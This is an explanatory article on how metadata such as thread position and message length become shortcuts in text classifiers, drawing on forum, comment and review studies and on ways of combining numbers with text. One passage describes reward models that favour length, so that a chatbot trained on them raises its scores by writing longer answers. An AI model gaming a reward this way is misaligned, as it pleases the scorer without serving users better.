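# Thread Position, Message Length and Other Metadata as Shortcuts in Text Classifiers

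## What a shortcut is in a classifier of messages

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of categories. Mail services use them to catch spam, and forums use them to find messages that staff should read. Most classifiers are trained on examples. Developers collect texts, label each with the correct category, and adjust the program until its answers match the labels.

Many classifiers receive metadata along with a message's text. A forum's database, for example, records who wrote a message, when, and where it falls in the conversation, and developers can pass any of this to the classifier. A metadata feature is a number or category that describes something about a message other than its content, which is what the words say. Metadata features can help, but a classifier may come to rely on them for answers that should depend on the content. This may go unnoticed because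 the answers are mostly right.

### A classifier that looks for messages needing a reply

A classifier might estimate whether a forum message needs a reply from a moderator, using the message's text, its thread position (1 for the opening message, 2 for the next, and so on) and its word count. If someone opens a thread with "Has anyone else felt worse since the change of tablets? I don't know who to ask.", the inputs are that text, the position 1 and the word count 16. The output is a probability, say 0.8, and the forum's software puts every message above 0.5 into the moderators' queue.

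A feature is anything the model can use to make a prediction. Thread position and word count are one feature each, while the text supplies many, because most designs treat every word or word piece as a separate feature. A training label is the correct answer attached to a training example, in this case "needs a reply" or "does not". An attribution is the score that an explanation tool gives a feature for its part in a prediction. LIME and SHAP are two widely used tools. For the message above, either might give 0.3 to thread position and 0.2 to the word "worse". The classifier is given message length as the word count, and it can also infer length from the text.

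The example is invented but close to a real task. Milne, Pink and colleagues (2016), in *CLPsych 2016 Shared Task*, gave research teams 65,024 posts from ReachOut, an Australian peer-support forum for people aged 14 to 25. Three judges had labelled 1,227 of the posts by how urgently a moderator should step in: crisis, red, amber, or green for posts that other members could safely handle. Merging crisis, red and amber turns the task into the example's yes-or-no question, with yes as the answer for 398 of the 947 training posts. Brew (2016), in *Classifying ReachOut posts with a radial basis function SVM*, described one of the three systems that tied for first place. Its inputs were the words, the author's role on the site, the number of likes, and whether the post was the first in its thread.

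What a classifier can learn depends on what its labels record. ReachOut's judges read each post in its thread and decided whether a moderator ought to respond. An easier method is to use the forum's history and count a message as needing a reply if it got one. Chandrasekaran, Kan and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Instructor Intervention from MOOC Forums*, did this for the discussion forums of 61 online courses, where the platform marks instructors' posts, so no hand labelling was needed. But whether a message got a reply is a poor measure of whether it needed one. Cohan, Young and colleagues (2017), in *Triaging Content Severity in Online Mental Health Forums*, found that moderators' response times on ReachOut did not correlate with the severity of the posts. *When to reply?* (2019) reports that instructors' choice of threads to answer depended partly on where a thread appeared in their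 view of the forum. The example classifier's labels are like ReachOut's, in that somebody read the message and judged whether it needed a reply.

### Shortcuts

The general idea comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), who use "shortcut" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* to mean a decision rule that does well on the usual tests but fails when conditions change. In a toy experiment, they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance on pictures that broke the arrangement, because it had learned the positions instead of the shapes.

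The usual test could not have revealed this shortcut. Developers normally hold back a random portion of their data and measure accuracy on it, but that portion contains the same accidental patterns as the rest. In the star and moon pictures, rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) all solve the task, so high accuracy on held-back pictures doesn't show which rule the classifier learned. Developers need different data to tell the rules apart, such as pictures with the objects moved or resized.

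A message's position in its thread is a kind of location too. If most of the messages that need a reply in the training data open their threads, the rule "position 1, so reply" will score well on held-back messages from the same forum without using the text. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a medical case that is closer to metadata. A classifier seemed to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, in part from a metal token visible on the scan, and predicted pneumonia largely from that hospital's overall rate of the disease.

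In a message classifier, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid basis for the label under the task's definition, and that may not predict the label in other data.

### Two criteria: acceptance and stability

That definition depends on two questions that it helps to ask separately. The first is whether a person who understands the task would accept the feature as a reason for the label. The second is whether the link between the feature and the label will hold where the classifier will be used.

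In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) offer a usable test of whether the link between a word and a label is genuine. They count it as genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in the choice of label. In film reviews, "wonderful" passes this test, but "Spielberg" fails. The name goes with positive reviews but conveys no praise, so replacing it with another director's name would not change the correct label. Two annotators who sorted words this way agreed 96% of the time. A trained model's weights are no substitute for that judgement. In Wang and Culotta's classifier of film reviews, "seagal" (an actor known for martial-arts films) had a larger weight than "failure".

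The same test can be applied to thread position and word count, and the result depends on the task. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", which matters a good deal for metadata because the same number can be a proper reason for a label in one task and irrelevant in another.

Whether a feature keeps predicting a label has to be tested on data. The word "Spielberg" predicts praise only until Spielberg makes a bad film. Forum habits also vary. In the course forums that Chandrasekaran and colleagues studied, instructors stepped into anywhere from 0% of threads in one course to 76% in others, so a model trained on one teaching team's habits may have learned little about the next team's.

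A classifier that looks for the opening question of each thread can legitimately use thread position, because being first is part of what "opening" means. Position 1 marks the opening question on forums that number their messages in order, but this could fail in an archive that lost its early messages or on a forum where moderators open every thread with a notice. Withholding the position from this classifier would only make its task harder.

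Now suppose a classifier has to judge whether a message is abusive. An insult is abusive whether it appears in the first message or the fortieth. If abuse in the training data tends to come late in long arguments, thread position will predict the label. But it fails on acceptance, because no moderator would cite it as grounds for removing a message, and on stability, because the pattern could disappear as soon as the forum started locking long threads.

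It is harder to say whether thread position is a shortcut in the reply classifier. ReachOut's judges worked from a flowchart of questions, such as whether the author is currently distressed and whether the author would feel underserved without a reply. No question mentions position or length, but some depend on the thread. One asks whether the author is following up on their own earlier red or crisis post. So thread position can be a proxy for reasons that the task accepts, though it is not one of them. Milne and colleagues remark that a first-in-thread flag may be useful "given how the data was annotated". This seems as much a caution as a recommendation, because a link that comes from one annotation procedure may not hold under another.

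It is hard to say whether the flag helped on ReachOut. Brew's submitted system kept all the metadata by assumption. A later automatic feature search kept the likes but dropped the author's role and the first-in-thread flag. The reduced system looked better on one development set of 161 posts, and the full system on another. The difference came mainly from a single crisis post that the reduced system happened to get right. The full system did better on the official test posts, and Brew attributes the choice to luck.

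A feature can pass one test, acceptance or stability, and fail the other. A slang word for despair is a good reason to call a moderator, but it may drop out of use in two years. Conversely, a feature that no one would accept as a reason might predict the label for as long as the forum exists. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by their failure elsewhere, so their definition would not cover such a feature. Wang and Culotta give grounds for objecting to it anyway. Names of ethnic groups correlate with the "toxic" label in online comments because those groups are often harassed, and a classifier that uses the names will flag harmless comments about the groups too often, even if its overall accuracy never drops. In practice nobody can promise that a link will last, so a feature that no one would accept as a reason deserves suspicion even if no one has yet seen it fail.

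### Association, reliance and attribution

Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the data and the task. A particular model may or may not use the feature, and if it does, an explanation tool may or may not reveal that use.

Association is a statistical link between a feature and the label in a dataset. A feature value *a* and a label *y* are associated when P(*y* | *a*) differs from P(*y*). For example, if 40% of all messages need a reply and 70% of opening messages do, then position 1 is associated with needing a reply. Measuring association does not require a model.

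A trained model's reliance on a feature is how much its output changes when that feature changes and the rest of the input stays fixed. For example, the message about the tablets could be moved from position 1 to position 6 with its text and word count unchanged. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the model relies on thread position for that message.

Attribution, the score from the explanation tool, depends on both the model and the tool's settings. The tool has to make a feature absent by deleting it or replacing its value, and a different choice can change the score.

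A pattern can be associated with a label in the training data without the classifier relying on it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same collection of sentence pairs to classify whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. One surface pattern was a word such as "there" or "is" in the first sentence together with "no" or "none" in the second. Pairs with this pattern had the label "contradiction" 72% of the time, and the odds of that label were 5.39 times as high with the pattern as without it. Ravuru and Srivastava then had a language model rewrite such pairs to remove the pattern but keep the relation between the sentences. Across 78 rewritten pairs, BERT's probability for "contradiction" fell by about 7 percentage points on average, while RoBERTa's barely changed.

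The strength of an association also did not predict whether the models used it. Both models relied on the second sentence being more than one and a half times as long as the first, although this pattern had a lower odds ratio, 3.26 for the label "neither". The effect sizes are approximate because a rewrite cannot hold every other property of a sentence constant. These patterns are in the wording rather than supplied as numbers, but a trained model can similarly leave thread position unused even when it predicts the label.

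A classifier can also rely on a feature to which an explanation attributes nothing. Suppose the reply classifier depends heavily on thread position, and a developer explains its predictions with a tool that deletes a few words at a time from the message and records how the probability changes. Every altered copy still has position 1, so the tool lists only words, even though changing the position from 1 to 6 would flip the prediction. A tool that does score position can also miss this reliance. If it simulates absence by substituting positions from other messages, and those messages are all opening ones, it replaces 1 with 1, the probability doesn't change, and the tool reports a score of zero.

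The opposite error is to conclude that a metadata feature matters more than the text because a tool ranks it above every word. Suppose a classifier adds up contributions, starting from −2, and recommends a reply, sending the message to a moderator, when the total is above zero. In a 60-word message, thread position contributes 0.9, the strongest word contributes 0.4, and the other 59 words together contribute 2.6. The text therefore contributes 3.0, and the total is 1.9, so the message goes to a moderator. A ranked list of attributions puts thread position first, with more than twice the score of any word. Yet without thread position the total would be 1.0, and the message would still go to a moderator. Without the text's contribution the total would be −1.1, and it would not. Every score on the list is correct, but each word is scored separately, so the ranking doesn't show that the text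 as a whole contributes more than thread position.

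## Why thread position and message length predict labels

On the example forum, 70% of opening messages need a reply, compared with 40% of all messages. An association like this comes either from how people write and read messages or from how somebody collected and labelled them. Its origin affects whether it will hold on another forum and whether a classifier that ignored it would lose useful information.

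### Early messages get more attention

Many datasets take their labels from readers' behaviour, such as votes or replies. Readers can only vote on or reply to comments they have seen, so these labels partly depend on how many people saw each comment.

*Top Comment or Flop Comment?* (Risch and Krestel, 2020) reports this effect in 61 million comments from the Guardian's website. News sites usually list the oldest comments first, and most readers never go past the first page. Among the first ten comments on an article, earlier ones received more upvotes and replies on average, which Risch and Krestel attribute to greater exposure.

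They wanted to train a model to recognise engaging comments from the text alone, so they had to remove the effect of position from the labels. They kept only the first ten comments on each article and discarded articles with fewer than ten. To allow for some articles having more readers than others, they replaced each comment's upvotes with its share of the total for those ten comments:

*s*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ / (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*₁₀)

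Here *v*ᵢ is the number of upvotes for the comment in position *i*. A third comment with 12 of the 60 upvotes has a share of 20%. That share is compared only with the shares of third comments on other articles. The upper half of the third comments are labeled "top" and the lower half "flop", and comments in every other position are labeled the same way. P(top | position) is therefore 0.5 at every position, so position can't predict the label. A stricter version of the dataset keeps only the top and bottom 10% at each position.

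Comparing comments only with others at the same thread position may remove more than the effect of exposure. If the people who comment first also tend to write better comments, it hides that difference too.

Display order can't fully explain the early advantage. In *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums*, Böwing and Gildersleve (2024) analysed 1.2 million comments from the Austrian newspaper Der Standard, whose site lists the newest comments first by default. Early comments still did better. In regressions that control for other features of the comment and article, a comment posted one standard deviation later (on a logarithmic scale of hours since publication) received about 22% fewer upvotes and about 24% fewer downvotes. The fall in both suggests that fewer people saw the late comments, perhaps because most readers visit an article soon after it appears.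 Downvotes should have risen if readers simply thought less of late comments.

The newspaper's staff also pin comments they consider valuable, and a dataset could use those pins as labels instead of votes. That would make the problem worse, because the same delay cut a comment's odds of being pinned by about 70%. Staff may do most of their reading while an article is new, or they may see little use in pinning a comment once the discussion is over.

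An early message can have an advantage even when only one reader's opinion counts. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) used these awards to study persuasion. According to The Independent, they found that people who replied first were more likely to persuade the original poster than those who replied later. The original poster may read the first replies more carefully, or someone may have already made the best argument before later challengers reply. Practised debaters might also reply faster, so position would partly reflect skill.

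### Conversations open and close in regular ways

Position can also predict a label because people say different things at different points in a conversation. On a support forum, people usually start a thread because they have a problem, and a thread that goes well may end with thanks. The content of an opening message therefore makes it more likely to need a reply, regardless of how many people see it.

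In *Characterizing and Curating Conversation Threads*, Backstrom, Kleinberg and colleagues (2013) identified words in opening posts that helped predict how many comments a thread would get. "Anybody" was associated with longer threads on Facebook, and "thank" with shorter ones on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss their work.

Closing messages differ in length as well as wording. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) studied 187 million emails between pairs of Yahoo Mail users. Replies grew slightly longer as a thread went on, but the last reply was much shorter than the ones before it and took much longer to arrive. Word count should therefore help a classifier detect the end of a conversation.

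The last message has the highest number in its thread, but a classifier can't determine from the number 4 alone whether the thread will stop at 4 or at 40. Let *h*(*k*) be the probability that a thread which has reached message *k* stops there. Position helps predict endings only if *h*(*k*) changes with *k*. If every message had the same 25% chance of being the last, position would not help the classifier predict which one was.

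Kooti and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the last email in a thread from 83 features, none of which described what the emails said. It was right 65.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% for always giving the more common answer. The email's step in the thread was one of the features, but the five strongest all measured how many words the two correspondents typically sent or received in a day.

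In *Find The Conversation Killers*, Jiao, Li and colleagues (2018) collected political discussions from Reddit and dialogue from films. They picked one message from each conversation, removed everything after it, and predicted whether anyone had replied. In both collections, a message was more likely to be the last if the conversation was already long.

Longer posts on Reddit were more likely to get a reply, while longer speeches in films were more likely to end the conversation. Jiao and colleagues point out that many Reddit threads start with a question and end with a short thank-you once somebody has answered it. A rule about length learned from one collection would be backwards in the other.

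Jiao and colleagues trained a linear classifier on all their features, then retrained it with one group left out at a time. This tests how much the classifier needs the length features, which the associations alone don't show. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

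| Features given to the Reddit classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| All features | 0.833 |
| All except length of post and thread | 0.831 |
| All except time between posts | 0.814 |
| All except word features | 0.813 |

Removing the length features barely reduced performance, probably because the remaining features, including the words, already carried most of the same information. More surprisingly, removing the word features reduced performance about as much as removing the time between posts. That version kept the scores for positive and negative sentiment, so it still had a little information about the content, but it did nearly as well as a classifier with all of the text.

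Jiao and colleagues also compared two neural networks that received only text. One received just the message being classified and reached an AUC of 0.644. The other also received the earlier messages and reached 0.834. Much of the gain presumably comes from having the text that the message responds to. But the second network processes the conversation as a sequence of messages, so it may also encode how many there have been. Developers who leave thread position out of the inputs may therefore still be supplying it through the earlier messages.

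Backstrom and colleagues avoided differences in position by observing all their threads at the same point. For Facebook posts with at least five comments, they used the first five to predict whether the thread would reach eight. For Wikipedia discussions with at least two comments, they predicted whether there would be a third. Their features included the timing of the comments, the order in which people joined, and the length of each comment.

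The full set of features gave an AUC of 0.729 on Facebook and 0.627 on Wikipedia. A version using only words from the opening post did little better than guessing, at 0.529 and 0.505. This is weak evidence that text doesn't help predict the labels, because that version used just 50 selected terms for Facebook and 30 for Wikipedia, and no words from the comments.

On Facebook, the time it took for five comments to arrive gave an AUC of 0.695 by itself. Adding the number of different commenters and the length of the fifth comment raised the AUC by about 0.01 each. On Wikipedia, the length of the second comment was the most important feature, ahead of the time it took to arrive. This measure of importance doesn't show the direction of the effect, so we can't tell from it whether long second comments keep a discussion going or settle it.

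### Longer messages often get higher ratings

The Guardian labels were still clearly associated with length after the effect of position was removed. The comments with the largest shares of upvotes averaged 76 words, and those with the smallest averaged 44. For replies, the averages were 77 and 39.

Risch and Krestel tested a classifier that received only a comment's length. On a test set with equal numbers of top and flop comments, where guessing gives 50%, it was right 61% of the time for upvotes and 63% for replies. Their neural network, which received the text, reached 71% and 70%. The length-only classifier therefore achieved more than half of the network's improvement over guessing, and the network may have used length too.

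Longer comments may get more upvotes because they attract more attention of every kind, or because readers take length as a sign of effort or quality. A count of upvotes can't separate attention from approval. On Der Standard, where readers can also downvote, Böwing and Gildersleve found that comments with one standard deviation more sentences got about 3% more upvotes and 8% more downvotes, with vocabulary, readability and other features held fixed. Shorter comments therefore had a slightly higher ratio of upvotes to downvotes. Staff were more likely to pin longer comments, so the direction of the association between length and label depends partly on whether the label comes from readers or staff.

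The link between length and label can also depend on where developers draw the line between classes. Risch and Krestel repeated their experiment on Amazon book reviews, with classes based on helpfulness votes. The classifier that received only length was right 67% of the time when trained on the top and bottom 10% of reviews. When trained on the top and bottom halves and tested on the same reviews, it was right only 34% of the time, far worse than guessing.

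Risch and Krestel explain that the classifier couldn't learn a suitable threshold because the two halves had almost the same average length, 1,076 and 1,055 characters. In the narrower set, the averages were 677 and 1,387. If both pairs list the classes in the same order, the association also reversed direction, which would explain an accuracy so far below 50%.

Length preferences matter for language models too, because developers train many of them on human ratings. They show people two answers to the same question, record which one each person prefers, and train a reward model to predict the choice. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, usually under the assumption that

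P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Suppose raters choose the longer answer 60% of the time. A reward model that doesn't use the answers' content can match this rate by scoring the longer answer 0.41 higher, because ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. If developers then train a chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, it can easily raise its scores by writing longer ones.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) found that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement that reinforcement learning from human feedback brought in their experiments. This is an early result, and the effect may differ in size in newer reward models.

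A similar bias can arise when developers use a language model to choose between two answers. If the model tends to choose longer answers, datasets that use its choices as labels will favour them too, and a classifier trained on those labels can learn the preference even if no human rater expressed it. Some evaluations therefore use length-controlled scoring, which estimates the result for answers of equal length.

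A rater may prefer longer answers because they are better, so the preference alone doesn't establish a bias. A fairer test is to pad an answer with repetition, adding no information, and ask the rater to compare it with the original. If the rater prefers the padded version, length itself has affected the rating.

### Classes that come from different sources

Sometimes the association comes entirely from how researchers assembled the data. Risch and Krestel describe an earlier project by Kolhatkar and Taboada on recognising constructive comments. Its positive examples were comments picked by New York Times editors, and its negative examples were Yahoo News comments that annotators had marked as not constructive.

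When all the constructive comments in a dataset come from the New York Times and all the unconstructive ones come from Yahoo, any difference between the two sites' comments can predict the label. If one site has longer comments, perhaps because it sets a higher limit, length will seem to be related to constructiveness. Statistical adjustment can't fix this, because all comments from the same site have the same label. Developers would need unconstructive comments from the New York Times, or constructive ones from Yahoo, to separate constructiveness from source. Collections of real and fake news, such as the English ISOT corpus and an Urdu corpus, raise the same concern if the two classes come from different writers or publishers.

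A weaker form of the problem can arise when both sources contain both classes. Suppose a developer combines equal numbers of messages from a crisis forum and a hobby forum. On the crisis forum, 70% of messages need a reply and 80% are short. On the hobby forum, 20% need a reply and 20% are short. Within each forum, short and long messages are equally likely to need a reply. In the combined data:

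P(needs reply | short) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

P(needs reply | long) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30

In the combined data, short messages are twice as likely to need a reply, although length makes no difference within either forum. A classifier could learn to predict that a message needs a reply because it is short, much as the X-ray classifier learned to use the hospital. Unlike in the news example, the developer can detect this by measuring the association between length and label separately on each forum.

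### When position and length are real evidence

Some of these associations exist for good reasons. A longer answer has room for more facts, steps and examples. *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView* compares the forum's most successful persuaders with equally active users who persuaded fewer people. The successful group wrote longer comments and was also more likely to give external evidence for its claims. The Cornell Daily Sun (2016) reports that Tan and colleagues also found a positive association between word count and persuasion. If evidence makes comments both more persuasive and longer, length is a reasonable clue to persuasiveness.

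Message length is still an indirect sign of quality, which a classifier could look for directly in the content. *What makes a high-quality user-generated answer?* tested several groups of features on question-and-answer sites, and those appraising an answer's content predicted its quality best, ahead of social and textual features. Length might be worth using where a good appraisal of content is hard to obtain, but padding will then raise an answer's score.

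Using thread position is easier to justify when the classifier receives one message at a time, because position supplies some of the missing context. For example, "Still the same this morning" is ambiguous by itself. If it is the ninth message in a support thread, the previous eight probably haven't solved the problem, and a moderator may want to step in.

On ChangeMyView, a late message can signal failure. Some exchange between a challenger and the original poster was a good sign, but The Independent reports that after five rounds the challenger had virtually no chance of a delta. An exchange is more likely to reach a sixth round if the first five haven't changed anyone's mind, so the number of rounds helps predict the outcome even if the extra rounds did no harm.

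But "Thanks, all sorted now" can also be the ninth message. If the classifier adds a fixed amount for late positions, it will raise this message's score as much as the complaint's. Giving the classifier the earlier messages would usually work better. Jiao and colleagues got a large gain from doing so, which suggests that a single message can leave out a lot.

Conditional probability gives a more exact way to put the question. Let *c* be the content of a message, *m* its thread position or length, and *y* the label. If

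P(*y* | *c*, *m*) = P(*y* | *c*)

then the metadata adds nothing once the content is known. Position could still predict the label by itself, as it would if opening messages needed replies only because they contained questions. A classifier that understood the questions would have no use for the position, although an imperfect one might still benefit from it.

If the two probabilities differ, the metadata predicts something about the label that the content doesn't. The difference could have a legitimate cause, such as an unsolved problem earlier in the thread, or it could come from flawed labels, such as votes that depend on exposure or ratings that reward padding. Accuracy on held-out messages can't distinguish these cases, because position or length will improve it in both.

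Developers can learn more from the people who supply the labels. For the reply classifier, they could show moderators a sample of late messages, first alone and then with the rest of the thread. If moderators change "Still the same this morning" from "does not need a reply" to "needs a reply" after they read the earlier messages, position was a proxy for context that the task allows them to use. To test whether position affects the labels directly, the developers could keep the visible context the same and change only the number shown beside the message. If the moderators' answers change, the number itself is influencing the labels.

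## How numbers enter a text classifier and why training favours them

Developers who give the reply classifier thread position and word count have to combine two numbers with a text of any length, and there are four common ways to do this. They differ in what the classifier receives and in what can go wrong, but in all of them the classifier tends to learn to use the numbers before it learns which words matter. A model can also learn to use message length even when developers don't supply it.

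### Joining the numbers to the text's vector

Most text classifiers turn a message into a vector, a list of numbers with a fixed size. In the simplest designs, each number counts how often one word occurs. BERT and most current language models are transformers, neural networks whose layers repeatedly update a vector for each token (a word or word piece) using the vectors of other tokens. A classifier built on BERT's base version usually represents the whole message with one vector of 768 numbers. Developers can append thread position and word count to make 770, and a final layer then computes

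score = **w** · **v** + *a* × position + *b* × length + *c*

Here **v** is the text's vector, and training sets the weights **w**, *a* and *b* and the constant *c*. Because the formula only adds its parts, position 9 changes the scores of "Thanks, all sorted now" and "Still the same this morning" by the same amount. The effect of position can depend on the text only if the model has further layers after the join.

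*Benchmarking Multimodal AutoML for Tabular Data with Text Fields* (Shi, Mueller and colleagues, 2021) compared designs of this kind on 18 prediction tasks, such as pricing second-hand goods and recognising toxic comments. In the late-fusion model, separate networks process the text and the numbers, and the resulting vectors are joined shortly before the prediction. In the early-fusion model, each number becomes a vector the same size as a token's, and six transformer layers process the numbers and tokens together.

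Extreme values are a problem for any design that multiplies a number by a weight. If most threads on a forum have fewer than ten messages, a weight that suits the usual range will produce a huge contribution at position 600. *Revisiting Multimodal Transformers for Tabular Data with Text Fields* (Bonnier, 2024) avoids this by describing each number by its distance from a few reference values, such as the minimum, quartiles and maximum of the training data. The model learns a vector for each reference value and represents a new number as an average of those vectors, weighted in proportion to 1/distance. If the reference values are positions 1, 2, 4, 9 and 60, the vector for position 3 comes about 37% from position 2, 37% from position 4, and less than 1% from position 60.

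This keeps the number's contribution bounded but works less well outside the training range. Position 600 is almost equally far from all five reference values, so each gets a weight between 19% and 22%. The resulting vector is close to a plain average of the five, which gives the model little sign that the message came unusually late.

### Writing the numbers into the text

Developers can instead serialise the metadata by writing it into the text, as in "position: 3 | words: 42 | text: ...". The classifier then receives a single string, which an ordinary language model can process without changes to its design.

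The drawback is that a number becomes a string of characters. The model has to learn from examples that 41 and 42 are close, and it may split a long number into several tokens. Shi and colleagues rounded numbers to three significant digits before serialising them, so word counts of 1,237 and 1,242 would both become 1,240. Splitting also causes problems for explanation tools that hide one token at a time. *SHAP Explanations for Multimodal Text-Tabular Models* (Burton and Al Moubayed, 2023) gives an example in which hiding part of a film's serialised data changed its running time from 98 minutes to 8.

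Transformers also have a maximum input size, which was 512 tokens in Shi and colleagues' tests. If developers put the metadata after the text and the software cuts off the end, only the longest messages lose their metadata, so a missing position indicates a long message. Shi and colleagues avoided this by trimming whichever field was longest.

A classifier may also make little use of serialised numbers. One of the 18 tasks is to predict a news article's category, and the numbers are more useful for this than the text. In Burton and Al Moubayed's *Supplementary Information*, BERT with serialised inputs was right 25% of the time on this task, compared with 54% for an equal-weight average of a text model and a metadata model. Shi and colleagues got 48% with serialised inputs and a different transformer, so serialisation doesn't always fail this badly.

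### Averaging two models or stacking a third on top

In a weighted average, one model receives only the text and another receives only the metadata. The final probability is

*P* = *w* × *P*(text model) + (1 − *w*) × *P*(metadata model)

The weight *w* limits the metadata's influence. If *w* is 0.75, no change in thread position can move the result by more than 0.25. But the average has the same weakness as the simple sum above. If moving a message to another position raises the metadata model's probability by 0.4, an equal-weight average rises by 0.2 regardless of the message's text. Developers usually choose *w* by testing on held-back messages, so a shortcut that also works on those messages will lead them to give the metadata model more weight.

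Stacking replaces the fixed weight with another trained model, which receives the predictions of the text and metadata models along with the original metadata. It could learn, for example, to discount the text model's prediction for messages very late in a thread. The metadata therefore reaches this model twice, directly and through the metadata model's prediction. In Shi and colleagues' best system, the network that processed the text also received the metadata, which added a third route. No single weight in such a system gives the total influence of thread position.

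Stacked models also overfit easily. A model's predictions are more accurate on its own training messages than on new ones, so a stacker trained on those predictions would rely on them too much. Shi and colleagues prevented this with five-fold cross-validation, in which each model makes predictions only for the fifth of the data left out of its training. Burton and Al Moubayed skipped this step to save computation and trained the stacker on a separate validation set. Some of their stackers overfitted. When identifying grape varieties from wine reviews, their stacked model with BERT was right 7% of the time, compared with 83% for the equal-weight average.

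Shi and colleagues' scores show what each method can achieve when it works. The average in the table mixes three measures (accuracy, AUC and, for numerical predictions, the share of variance explained), so it is only a rough guide.

| What the model receives | Average over 18 tasks | Toxic comments (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and categories only | 0.407 | 0.587 |
| Text only | 0.635 | 0.965 |
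| Numbers joined to text, early fusion | 0.658 | 0.967 |
| Numbers joined to text, late fusion | 0.664 | 0.966 |
| Serialised numbers and text | 0.662 | 0.967 |
| Text vector and numbers, passed to tree-based models | 0.638 | 0.587 |
| Weighted average | 0.676 | 0.957 |
| Stacked model | 0.684 | 0.967 |

Metadata hardly helped on the toxic-comment task, which is the closest to classifying forum messages. Text alone scored 0.965, and no combination scored above 0.967. More worryingly, tree-based models scored 0.587, no better than models that received no text, even though they received a vector from a transformer already trained on the comments. Shi and colleagues don't explain this. The cause could be a technical limit, such as too little training time for hundreds of extra columns in 100,000 examples. Whatever the cause, a classifier can receive text and apparently gain nothing from it.

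The combining method also changes which features SHAP ranks highest, as Burton and Al Moubayed found.

### How the scale of a number affects training

Word counts run into the hundreds, while a feature that records whether a word is present is only ever 0 or 1. This difference in scale can favour the word count before the classifier has learned anything from the data.

Developers often add a penalty to discourage large weights, usually the sum of the squared weights times a constant. Suppose a classifier gives message length, measured in words, a weight of 0.005. A 400-word message then gets 400 × 0.005 = 2 added to its score, and the squared weight is 0.005² = 0.000025. To add the same 2 for the presence of one particular word, the classifier needs a weight of 2, and the squared weight is 4. The penalty for the word's weight is 160,000 times as large for the same effect on this message's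 score.

Scale affects the speed of learning too. In plain gradient descent, the standard training method, each step changes a weight by

learning rate × error × feature value

The model multiplies the weight by the feature value again when it computes the score, so a step's effect on the score grows with the square of that value. For the 400-word message, a step on the length weight changes the score 160,000 times as much as a step on a word-presence weight. Steps that large make training unstable, so developers would have to lower the learning rate, which slows learning of the word weights. Optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each weight, reduce the ratio to roughly 400.

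The usual remedy is to rescale the numbers by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, as Shi and colleagues did for their neural networks. If messages average 100 words with a standard deviation of 100, the 400-word message's length becomes 3. A weight of 0.67 then adds 2 to the score, and its square is 0.44. That is still smaller than 4, but by a factor of 9 instead of 160,000.

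A number's units do not affect tree-based models, because they only test whether the number is above or below a threshold. These models can still favour numbers, because a word count offers many possible thresholds, one of which may fit the training data by luck, while a word that is either present or absent offers only one way to divide the messages.

### How length reaches a model that nobody gave it to

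A classifier can still learn to use message length after the word count is removed from its inputs. Suppose it receives only the number of times each word occurs. If training adds 0.005 to the weight of every word in the vocabulary, the score rises by 0.005 for each word in the message, exactly as it does with the length feature above. Dividing the counts by their total prevents this, although long messages may still use different words from short ones.

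Transformers can also learn to classify by length. In *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks for Transformer Encoder Models*, Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2023) describe encountering this problem while trying to predict which insurance claims would become very expensive, because files on costly claims differ in length from ordinary ones. They studied it on four public datasets: Amazon reviews and Yelp reviews, both labelled positive or negative; MNLI sentence pairs, labelled "follows", "contradicts" or "neither"; and QNLI pairs, labelled by whether the sentence answers the question.

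Discarding training examples created the length imbalance. The Yelp training set contained only negative reviews longer than 127 tokens and positive reviews shorter than that. The cut-off was 92 tokens for Amazon and 48 for QNLI. MNLI has three labels, so it had two cut-offs, 31 and 45. Length then predicted the label perfectly in training, although the text still contained everything the model needed to classify it properly.

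They fine-tuned RoBERTa on these datasets and tested it on three test sets. The first had the same length pattern as the altered training data. The second contained only examples that broke the pattern, such as short negative reviews. The third was the ordinary test set, which contained both kinds.

| Dataset | Normal training, ordinary test | Altered training, same length pattern | Altered training, ordinary test | Altered training, reversed pattern |
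|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 94.7% | 100% | 53.4% | 0% |
| Yelp | 97.6% | 100% | 56.0% | 0% |
| MNLI | 82.9% | 100% | 34.1% | 13.3% |
| QNLI | 91.4% | 100% | 46.3% | 0% |

On Yelp, the altered training therefore lowered accuracy by 41.6 percentage points when the test lengths returned to normal, and to zero when the pattern reversed. Models with normal training stayed within about a point of their ordinary accuracy on the reversed examples, so these examples weren't harder to classify.

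A developer who tested on a held-out part of the altered data would have seen only the 100% score, which made the models look better than normally trained ones.

Perfect separation by length is unrealistic, so Baillargeon and Lamontagne also let the lengths of the two classes overlap. With 80% overlap, accuracy on reversed examples fell from 97% to 89% on Yelp and from 94% to 77% on Amazon. With 50% overlap, it fell to 43% and 38%. Accuracy on examples that fitted the pattern rose to 98% or 99%. The 80% condition is the most informative, because the model still used length even though length determined the label with certainty for only about a fifth of the training examples and the words were almost certainly the better guide.

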